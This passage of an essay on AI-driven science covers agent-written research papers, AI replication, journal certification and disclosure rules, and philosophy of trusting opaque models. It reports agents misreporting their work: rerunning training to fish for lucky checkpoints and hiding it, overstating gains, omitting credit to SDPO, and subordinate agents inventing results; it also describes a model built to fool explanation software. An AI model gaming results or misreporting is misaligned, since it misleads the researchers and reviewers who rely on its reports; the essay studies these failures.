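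One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a prediction model was trained on, as when a bank starts lending in a new country. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on specialised processors and full web access.

The personas paper got a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other got a 1. The graders were impressed by the agents' literature searches and their ability to run hundreds of hours of computing without problems. They also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed.

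The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since a few failures don't show that every method will fail.

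The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, described the result as "dense and heavily hedged".

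The graders knew that software had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Neither bias seems likely to have changed the verdict, since both papers ran over the page limit and NeurIPS would have rejected them unread. The team had also helped the agents by extending the deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite. Two papers are too few to give a success rate for AI research in general.

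### A method the models had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group, asked two AI agents to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time.

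On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and some of the gain came from repeated runs. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for both. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both models had rerun almost identical training and benefited from the luckiest results. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both also gave little credit to the existing methods they had built on.

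The training data of newer models probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Its account of the work never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. So even models that could recall the method had trouble implementing it.

Kirgis and colleagues found much more honest reporting. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the lead agent caught it before the final draft. The difference may come from the task more than the model, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a failure when the goal was a good paper, but it hid its reruns when the goal was to beat a score. If so, honest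 reporting on one kind of project is weak evidence that a model will report honestly on another.

These models are no longer the newest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What a finished paper leaves out

A careful referee could have found the hand-picked data and the leap from six failures to "impossible", but not the reruns, which weren't reported. Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one, and its score varies by about 1 point from run to run. On average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score, so a referee who sees only that run sees a modest, believable improvement. Particle physicists would recognise this as the look-elsewhere effect, but only if they knew there had been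 ten runs.

Astra similarly borrows from SDPO. A specialist would probably have noticed the resemblance, but a referee from a neighbouring field might have praised Astra's originality. NeurIPS receives so many papers that referees often know little about a paper's exact topic. It tells them to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to check every line.

Epoch found the reruns by reading the transcripts, which journals don't normally ask for. Journals could at least require the part of a provenance record that lists every run and its score, generated by the computer that did the runs so that the agent can't edit it.

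Someone would still have to check the list against the paper. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI has moved the bottleneck in science from proposing hypotheses to checking them.

### Agents that rerun published studies

Agents may be able to do some of the checking themselves. In the CORE-Bench test, an agent is given the code and data from a published study and has to reproduce the results by installing the right software, running the code and finding the requested numbers in the output. The best score rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025, according to the summary site *AI R&D Automation*. In June, *Loop Daily* described a live experiment by a system called AutoSOTA, which was set up to reproduce new papers from the computer-vision conference CVPR and then improve on them.

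This is replication with the same method and data. It can expose missing files, numbers copied wrongly into a table and code that doesn't do what the paper describes. Journals have rarely had the staff for it, but cheap agents could run every submission's code before a referee opens the paper.

A successful rerun doesn't mean that the conclusion is right. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied a script that reproduced all their results, and the papers were still bad. A rerun also might not catch Fable 5's trick. If the agent saves the luckiest checkpoint, anyone who runs the same test on it will get the same inflated score. To detect this, a second team has to train the model from scratch several times and preferably test it on new data.

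### Is a second model an independent check?

When one AI system writes a paper and another replicates it, the two may share weaknesses. This concern already applies in AI companies. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people there increasingly use AI to write code, write the tests for it and check it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from a different company than Opus 4.8 and ran in different software. Sol showed nearly all the same failings as Opus, including running experiments too small to support a conclusion. If Sol had been asked to replicate Opus's work, it might well have made the same mistakes and agreed with a bad result.

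Overlap between the models' errors matters a great deal. If two models each miss 20 per cent of serious flaws and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4 per cent of the flaws. But if half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss all of those flaws, which make up 10 per cent of the total, and a few others by coincidence. That comes to about 11 per cent, nearly three times as many.

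However, Sol found a dataset in which the change had happened in the real world, while the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. So a second model adds something, and a model from another company probably adds more than another copy of the first.

Journals could measure how many flaws each model finds, and how often two models miss the same one, by planting known flaws in old papers, as LIGO planted false signals, and giving the papers to several models. The sample would have to include sound papers too. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether their AI reviewers recognised bad work or rejected everything, because both papers deserved rejection.

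### Judging the result apart from the researcher

Lu and colleagues propose that journals separate two certifications they now treat as one. Referees would judge quality as they do now, regardless of who or what produced the work. They would separately grade the contribution by asking whether the best automated system available at the time could have produced it from the published literature.

| Grade | What the work needed | Example |
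|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing beyond the reach of current systems | A catalogue comparing gene activity in sick mice and sick people |
| B | Human judgement at identifiable stages | Recognising that a mismatch arises because mice have a different share of one type of white blood cell |
| C | A rethinking of the field's assumptions | The 2017 proposal that a language network could do without processing words one at a time |

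The grades describe the kind of thinking involved, not the value of the result. A large replication study could be an A and extremely useful, while a C could turn out to be wrong.

To help referees decide, each field's editors would choose a set of problems. An independent body would run the best systems on them, perhaps every three months, and journals would publish the best output in reserved slots. A referee could compare a submission with these papers instead of guessing what software can do. The slots would also give work with no human contribution a place to be published honestly. The proposal is unclear about who could use the slots. It rules out open submission because people might send in poor papers to lower the standard, but one of its test cases sends an outside submission to a slot.

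Fluent writing and thorough citations used to suggest that an expert had put effort into a paper. Under their scheme, Lu and colleagues would sensibly count them only as minimum requirements.

Grade C is harder to defend. Referees are supposed to award it when a paper arrives, but the proposal says that such leaps can be recognised only in retrospect, because most referees would at first find them poorly supported. Even hindsight can mislead, as one of the proposal's historical examples shows. It credits the biochemist Otto Warburg with overturning the view that cancer cells have defective mitochondria (the parts that supply a cell's energy), but Warburg was that view's best-known defender.

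### A paper the referees can't follow

The proposal's two test cases are imaginary, and in both the referees simply find that the methods are sound and the claims well supported. The tests therefore show how papers would move through the system once somebody has established that they are right, but not how referees would establish that.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would pass the first layer, but only because Lean can check what referees can't. It would probably get an A or a B in the second layer, since the problem dates from 1859 and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. That grade would fairly describe how much of the thinking was human, though it may look absurd for such a famous theorem.

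Suppose an automated system submits a paper claiming that a pattern in blood tests predicts which patients will respond to a drug. The analysis takes 40,000 lines of code, and the pattern combines 300 measurements in a way that no doctor recognises. An honest referee would have to answer "I don't know" when asked whether the method is sound, but the review form offers only pass or fail. Journals will lose some true and useful results if referees fail everything they can't follow, but passing whatever looks competent would mean certifying papers on their presentation alone.

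For such papers, the first layer should instead establish which claims somebody has tested without relying on the derivation. Here, a hospital could apply the prediction rule to new patients without changing it and count the errors. The journal could then certify that the rule worked for those patients and state that nobody had examined its derivation. Without such a test, the journal could publish the paper as a hypothesis.

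This gap also affects the second layer. Lu and colleagues argue that grading software's work too highly does not harm knowledge, because the result is still valid and only the credit is wrong. That holds only if the first layer got the result right.

### Who signs, and who discloses

Journals base their authorship rules on responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided in 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't be accountable for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, also updated its guidance that year. Lu and colleagues accept the reasoning but point out that it leaves a person accountable for work they may not have directed or checked. They propose that this person state whether they supplied the idea, reviewed the output, directed the work as it progressed, or verified everything.

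The Journal of Econometrics asks authors to declare their use of AI when they first submit a paper, as Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) reports in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*. In the sample declaration, authors name the tool and their reason for using it, state that they reviewed and edited the content as needed, and take full responsibility. The rule covers only AI used to prepare the manuscript, which is a much smaller matter than AI used to choose the experiments. Alpöge could hardly have signed such a declaration for the 250,000-page prose version of his proof, since he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

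*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that the publisher Springer will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Such rules have a poor record, and authors who disclose AI use risk stigma and gain nothing. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and Bu of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. About 0.1 per cent of the papers disclosed using AI, although 70 per cent of journals had adopted disclosure policies.

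Mathematicians have recently become more open about using AI. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In biology, the share that acknowledge language models is 17 per cent (Abrishami, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*).

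De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 new preprints in two fields during one week in September. In 53, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics, in eight only for things like language or figures, and in six they said they had used none. The other 85 had no statement about AI, so nobody can tell how many involved it. De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors. Several promised to add a statement, and some refused to name the model they had used.

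Economists may use more AI than they disclose. Goldsmith-Pinkham estimates that between 25 and 50 per cent of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. The estimate is based on the papers' text rather than authors' disclosures, so it isn't directly comparable with the counts in mathematics.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure, and begins with an example that names GPT-5.6 Sol and lists its tasks, such as finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. De Bie wants mathematicians to go further and say which theorem or section the AI worked on, and whether it explored, proved or reviewed. Authors should also disclose any money or early access they got from an AI company.

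A statement like that would help a referee decide which parts to check most carefully, but it can include only what the author knows. Someone who had submitted Astra's training method could have named the model, the section and the task in good faith, but would not have known about SDPO if they hadn't read the logs.

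## May a community accept what none of its members understands?

An author who takes responsibility for an AI system's work may be vouching for steps that nobody has followed. Scientists have long relied on work they could not check themselves, as long as a colleague had done it. Philosophers disagree about whether relying on an opaque model is fundamentally different.

### Ninety-nine authors and one measurement

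In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of a physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and the team then split into five groups to analyse it. They measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 with charmed particles. Hardwig notes that many co-authors of such a paper would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

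A simplified version of the experiment involves five people. Anna knows that the camera was in focus, and Ben knows the energy of the beam. Carla takes Anna's word and concludes that the tracks in the pictures are real. David takes Ben's and Carla's word and calculates how often the particles appear. Eve reads David's result without having any of the evidence herself, and none of the other four has all of it.

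Hardwig's argument has three premises:

1. You can have good reason to believe something because you have good reason to think that somebody else has the evidence.
2. Scientists depend on such reasons for much of what they use, and often lack the training to judge the evidence themselves.
3. Their work still produces knowledge.

Therefore, either Eve can know the result without having the evidence, or only the group knows it and its members can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader.

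Hardwig also says that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is Alpöge's 17 million lines, the chain ends at a program, and even the whole community of mathematicians doesn't have the evidence. But if the evidence is that sound checkers accepted the proof, the chain ends with people. Sutherland knows what he ran, the kernels' developers know what acceptance means, and Loeffler and Stoll know what the formal statement says. On Hardwig's account, the community can therefore know that the hypothesis is true. It can't yet claim to know why, which is roughly what bothered Tymoczko about proofs that nobody can survey.

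Hardwig points out that Eve's belief adds nothing to the case for the result. The same goes for the beliefs of a thousand mathematicians who accept the Riemann hypothesis because of the joint statement. He also observes that doubts about an expert's motives matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test the argument. When nobody can follow a derivation, everyone is an outsider, so scientists have more reason than usual to ask who paid for the work and who picked the people checking it.

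### Somebody who can answer for the work

Anna can explain how she focused the camera, and her colleagues can blame her if she lied about it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks that scientists can't do without this kind of accountability:

1. Scientists can't check everything they use, so they have to trust the people who produced it.
2. Only someone who can take responsibility is a suitable object of trust. A colleague can betray you, but a thermometer can only disappoint you.
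3. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if they trust someone who understands it and answers for it, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.
4. Nobody fully understands an opaque AI model, including its developers.

Scientists who use such a model therefore rely on it blindly, and the usual account of why scientists may depend on each other doesn't apply to this kind of reliance.

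Koskinen argues that a low error rate is not enough, because research involves value judgements, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Normally a person makes that choice and can defend it, but the equivalent can arise inside a network without anybody choosing it. For example, if a diagnostic network made more mistakes for one racial group, a hospital could measure the difference, but nobody could explain why the network produced it.

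Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and a model could count as a single agent that the scientist answers for. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that tools can become part of a person's mind, and that people don't monitor their own memories either. But science doesn't accept memories unchecked. Historians distrust recollections because they know how memory fails. Scientists are supposed to justify their claims publicly, without relying on what went on in anyone's head. With an opaque model, there may be no separate justification to give.

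### What taking responsibility requires

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen asks too much of the person who takes responsibility for a model. Parents take responsibility for a three-year-old without knowing what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully know how their own minds reach conclusions, so if responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could trust a scientist. Peters proposes requiring only that developers can design, monitor and control a model so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also worries that Koskinen's condition would let AI companies deny responsibility for anything they didn't understand.

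In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters quotes Koskinen's rejoinder that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take *informed* responsibility for its workings. A researcher who lets an opaque model sort data can't explain the sorting criteria on request, as someone sorting by hand should be able to. Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, who can point to deposits in the brain scan, describe her training and cite her record. An opaque model with good explanation software could, in principle, offer something similar.

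Peters is right that complete understanding is too high a standard, since no human researcher meets it. But his comparison with human minds leaves out that when the neuroradiologist points to deposits, a colleague can look at them and judge whether they support her diagnosis, whatever led her to it. A highlighted patch on an X-ray helps in the same way only if a doctor can recognise what is there, and the networks that predicted race from an X-ray provided nothing a doctor could recognise.

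In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann argues that dependence on AI poses no new problem, and uses AlphaFold 2 as his counterexample to Koskinen. In his view, scientists need good empirical evidence that the network is reliable in a given context and trust in the people who gathered that evidence, but they don't need to trust anyone to understand the network.

This fits CASP, where biologists would have known whom to blame if somebody had leaked the answers. So Koskinen's demand for an accountable person can still be met, but that person answers for the test instead of the network. Ortmann's phrase "for a given context" is an important limit, because the CASP assessors can answer for AlphaFold's accuracy on their targets but not on a mutated protein in someone else's laboratory. They also didn't have to decide whether an error was unfair to anyone, which a hospital must do.

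### Reliable without being transparent

If tests can replace understanding, somebody has to decide which tests are enough. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a theory they call computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

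Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations, and say that much of it carries over to other uses of computers. Researchers may believe a simulation's results, even though they can't follow the calculation, if the simulation is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require them to know that it is. Durán and Formanek add this requirement, so researchers must also have reasons for trusting whatever showed the simulation to be reliable. They name four sources of evidence:

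| Source | What it tells you | Example: a simulation of river floods |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether the results match the world | Compare it with exact solutions, then with measured floods |
| Robustness | Whether the result depends on one model's simplifications | See whether differently built models flood the same streets |
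| Track record | How often earlier uses succeeded or failed | Look up its past forecasts |
| Expert knowledge | Whether the result makes sense to specialists | Ask an engineer who knows the river |

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself. Durán (2025) has since regrouped the evidence under technical performance, scientific practice and the social processes by which people come to regard an algorithm as reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* connects the theory to accountability by arguing that people who act on a system's results can't simply assume the results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

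The COVID-19 network that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt shows how much depends on the quality of these tests. The network's first test seemed to validate it, but the test images contained the same shortcuts as the training images. Computational reliabilism correctly implies that this test was not good evidence of reliability, but the theory alone would not show a researcher who has seen only this test what is wrong with it.

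### Where a track record runs out

Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a *similar* one. But discoveries often concern things unlike any seen before, where a track record helps least.

Even for ordinary uses, it's unclear which cases count as similar. Suppose a protein model predicts the right shape for 98 per cent of normal proteins but only 20 per cent of a certain kind of mutant. If 5 in every 100 proteins in a test are mutants of that kind, the model gets about 94 per cent right overall. A biologist studying one of these mutants could say that the prediction came from a process that is 94 per cent reliable, or from one that is 20 per cent reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have argued about it for decades. Here the biologist should obviously use the lower figure, but it is available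 only because somebody counted the mutants separately.

Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes a related mistake. Scientists have a history of taking a sign of credibility out of its original context and using it for a purpose it doesn't suit. Lee expects this to happen with AI tools that evaluate science. The Lean label on some of OpenAI's papers could mislead people in this way, because it covers only the statement that Lean checked.

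Defenders of reliabilism can reply that a track record is only one of the four sources. Durán and Formanek say that validation also includes extending a model to the conditions of its intended use and estimating whether it will be accurate enough there. A flood simulation can deal with a higher river than any on record because the same equations will still apply, whereas a network trained only on past floods has no such equations. The reply therefore works better for the simulations that Durán and Formanek had in mind than for many AI models. Duede (2022) goes further, arguing that three familiar justifications for believing a deep learning model all fail.

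A better reply is to look for a reliable process whose task stays the same even when the problem is new. The Riemann hypothesis was new territory for Claude, but the kernel was still checking one small step at a time, as it had for thousands of easier theorems. Its record on those theorems is therefore good but imperfect evidence that it can be trusted here, since an unusual type definition led it to accept the false Collatz proof. Physicists do something similar when they scramble the data from IceCube. They may have no experience of a particular neutrino source, but they understand what scrambling does to the signal from any source.

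### Where an idea came from and why to believe it

This suggests dividing the work, so that the opaque system proposes the idea and people test it by other means. The nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring of atoms after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but nobody believes in the ring because of the dream. Philosophers separate the context of discovery, where ideas come from, from the context of justification, where scientists give reasons for believing them. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that a model's opacity does no harm if scientists use the model only for discovery and justify the result without it. Koskinen agrees, and limits her own argument to models that people use for justification.

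The formula for gluon scattering is a clear example because physicists could test it with a recursion they already trusted, regardless of how GPT-5.2 found it.

Mizrahi argues in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* that scientists should use black-box systems for discovery but not for justification. He holds that "the computer said so" should never count as a reason, and appeals to the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, or "take nobody's word for it". The motto was always partly an aspiration, since Boyle's readers accepted much of what he reported on his word.

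In several of the cases, scientists can't keep the two contexts apart:

- **The model is part of the instrument.** IceCube's networks chose the events that make up its map of the Milky Way. Physicists can't throw out the networks and check the map without them, because nobody could sort that many flashes by hand.
- **The model has destroyed the alternative.** When a learned trigger at the LHC discards a collision, there is nothing left to examine.
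- **There are too many outputs.** Experimenters can't measure 200 million proteins, so biologists use most of AlphaFold's predictions without a separate test of each one.
- **Nobody can wait for the test.** If software decides that one radiologist is enough for a mammogram, a missed cancer may not show up for two years.

Mizrahi's rule would exclude all of these. That seems too strict, because scientists can justify relying on them with tests that anyone can inspect, such as IceCube's scrambled maps or the Swedish trial. A more useful rule would require the test to be open to inspection, even when the model isn't. Such a test supports a claim about how often the model is right. If a patient asks why the software cleared her mammogram, the hospital can tell her the software's error rate but may have nothing to tell her about her own case.

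The division also fails when the same data both suggest an idea and support it, as when agents pick one striking gene family out of thousands. Testing the idea on fresh data removes the problem. Without fresh data, the history of the discovery is part of the evidence, so a provenance record has to include the rejected candidates.

Philosophers also disagree about what to call an AlphaFold prediction that nobody has tested. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that can't all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions are not knowledge unless they follow from established principles, and that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, using a theory in which knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, much as in Hardwig's "we know". Terwilliger and colleagues would call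 the same predictions hypotheses. For a biologist in the laboratory, the choice of word matters less than whether the expected error is small enough for the job.

### What people lose without an explanation

People can benefit from a theorem they don't understand, just as they do from medicines such as lithium or the diabetes drug metformin. Anyone who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can now use it, even if they never learn what a theta lift is.

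Unlike a certificate, an explanation helps people guess where a result will stop holding and lets them use the idea elsewhere. It also reduces the testing needed when results are used together. Suppose a hospital uses 20 prediction rules that nobody understands, each of which has passed its own trial. Any of the 190 possible pairs might interact badly, for instance if one rule changes which patients the other is applied to. Doctors who knew what the rules were responding to could pick out the few pairs worth testing.

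In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) worries about discoveries that people can't use at all. To be useful, a finding has to become something like a therapy, a material or a policy, and pass through laboratories and regulators run by people. A finding expressed in concepts those people lack might never get through. Carter thinks metformin is a poor guide to such cases because it came out of a long series of human steps, from herbal medicine to clinical trials.

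Carter compares this with chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017 AlphaZero had taught itself the game in under four hours, and a human partner no longer added anything. Players now trust engines whose moves they can't explain, and have become stronger by studying them. Carter acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because chess has fixed rules and everyone can tell who won. Scientists may first have to work out what would count as success, as they did with Yang–Mills theory.

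Discoveries can also get lost among more results than anyone can sort, and this is already happening. Chemists are familiar with all the concepts used in GNoME's list of crystals, but they have no quick way to pick out the valuable entries.

### Thinking you understand

People can also lose understanding without noticing. Messeri and Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand more of the world than they do, or that they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose using AI in research, but they doubt that better technology alone will remove these risks and expect the risks to be harder to address once scientists depend on the tools.

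AlphaFold offers an example of the first illusion. It predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain gets there, yet people often say that it solved the protein-folding problem. Mizrahi quotes biologists who compare its prediction with skipping to the last scene of a film. GNoME could encourage the second illusion. Chemists who worked through its whole list might feel that they had searched very widely, but they would have neglected disordered materials, because its calculations assume that atoms sit in a regular order. A more accurate network trained on the same calculations would have the same gap.

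Opaque models can still sometimes help people understand things. The ophthalmologists whom Delavari and colleagues taught, for instance, learned something about eyes with the help of a network that nobody fully understands. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) examines the conditions under which deep networks can give people an explanation of the world.

### Explaining as a separate job

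Carter wants developers to build AI systems whose only task is to explain findings, along with places to store the findings so that people can question them. He compares this to a translation layer, software that lets two incompatible programs communicate. He notes that most money currently goes into making AI more capable or safer, and he thinks research groups and governments should pay for explanation too.

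The annotated edition from Sernau's group and Rubinstein's draft account gave the Riemann proof an early version of this treatment. Neither made the theorem much more certain, but they may help mathematicians use the method on other problems.

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. Koskinen points out that when a second, simpler model is used to explain an opaque one, nobody can guarantee that the simpler model gives the real reasons for the opaque model's output. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, make the same point about language models, whose stated reasons may have had nothing to do with their output.

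A simple rule can agree with an opaque model in most cases and still fail to explain how the model handles an entire group of cases. Suppose the rule gives the same answer as a diagnostic model for 950 of 1,000 patients, which makes it 95 per cent faithful by that measure. If the other 50 are the only patients with a rare disease, the rule doesn't help explain how the model diagnoses them.

A developer could even design a model to fool the explanation software. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and measures how the model's answer changes. In 2020 researchers built a model that based its decisions on race but detected the altered copies and answered those differently, so the explanation pointed to harmless features. Peters cites this experiment and accepts that no single method is foolproof. He recommends combining several, for example by hiding the features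 an explanation highlights and checking that the model's performance drops.

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on what it explains. If a hospital wants to know when its software will fail, the explanation has to match what the software does. Mathematicians can check a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis on its own, so it doesn't have to match Claude's reasoning or even the Lean code.

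If developers train a system to explain things by rewarding it whenever readers say they are satisfied, it may learn to produce whatever readers find persuasive. They could instead show people the explanation, ask them to predict what the model will do with new cases, including some it gets wrong, and reward the system when those predictions are correct.
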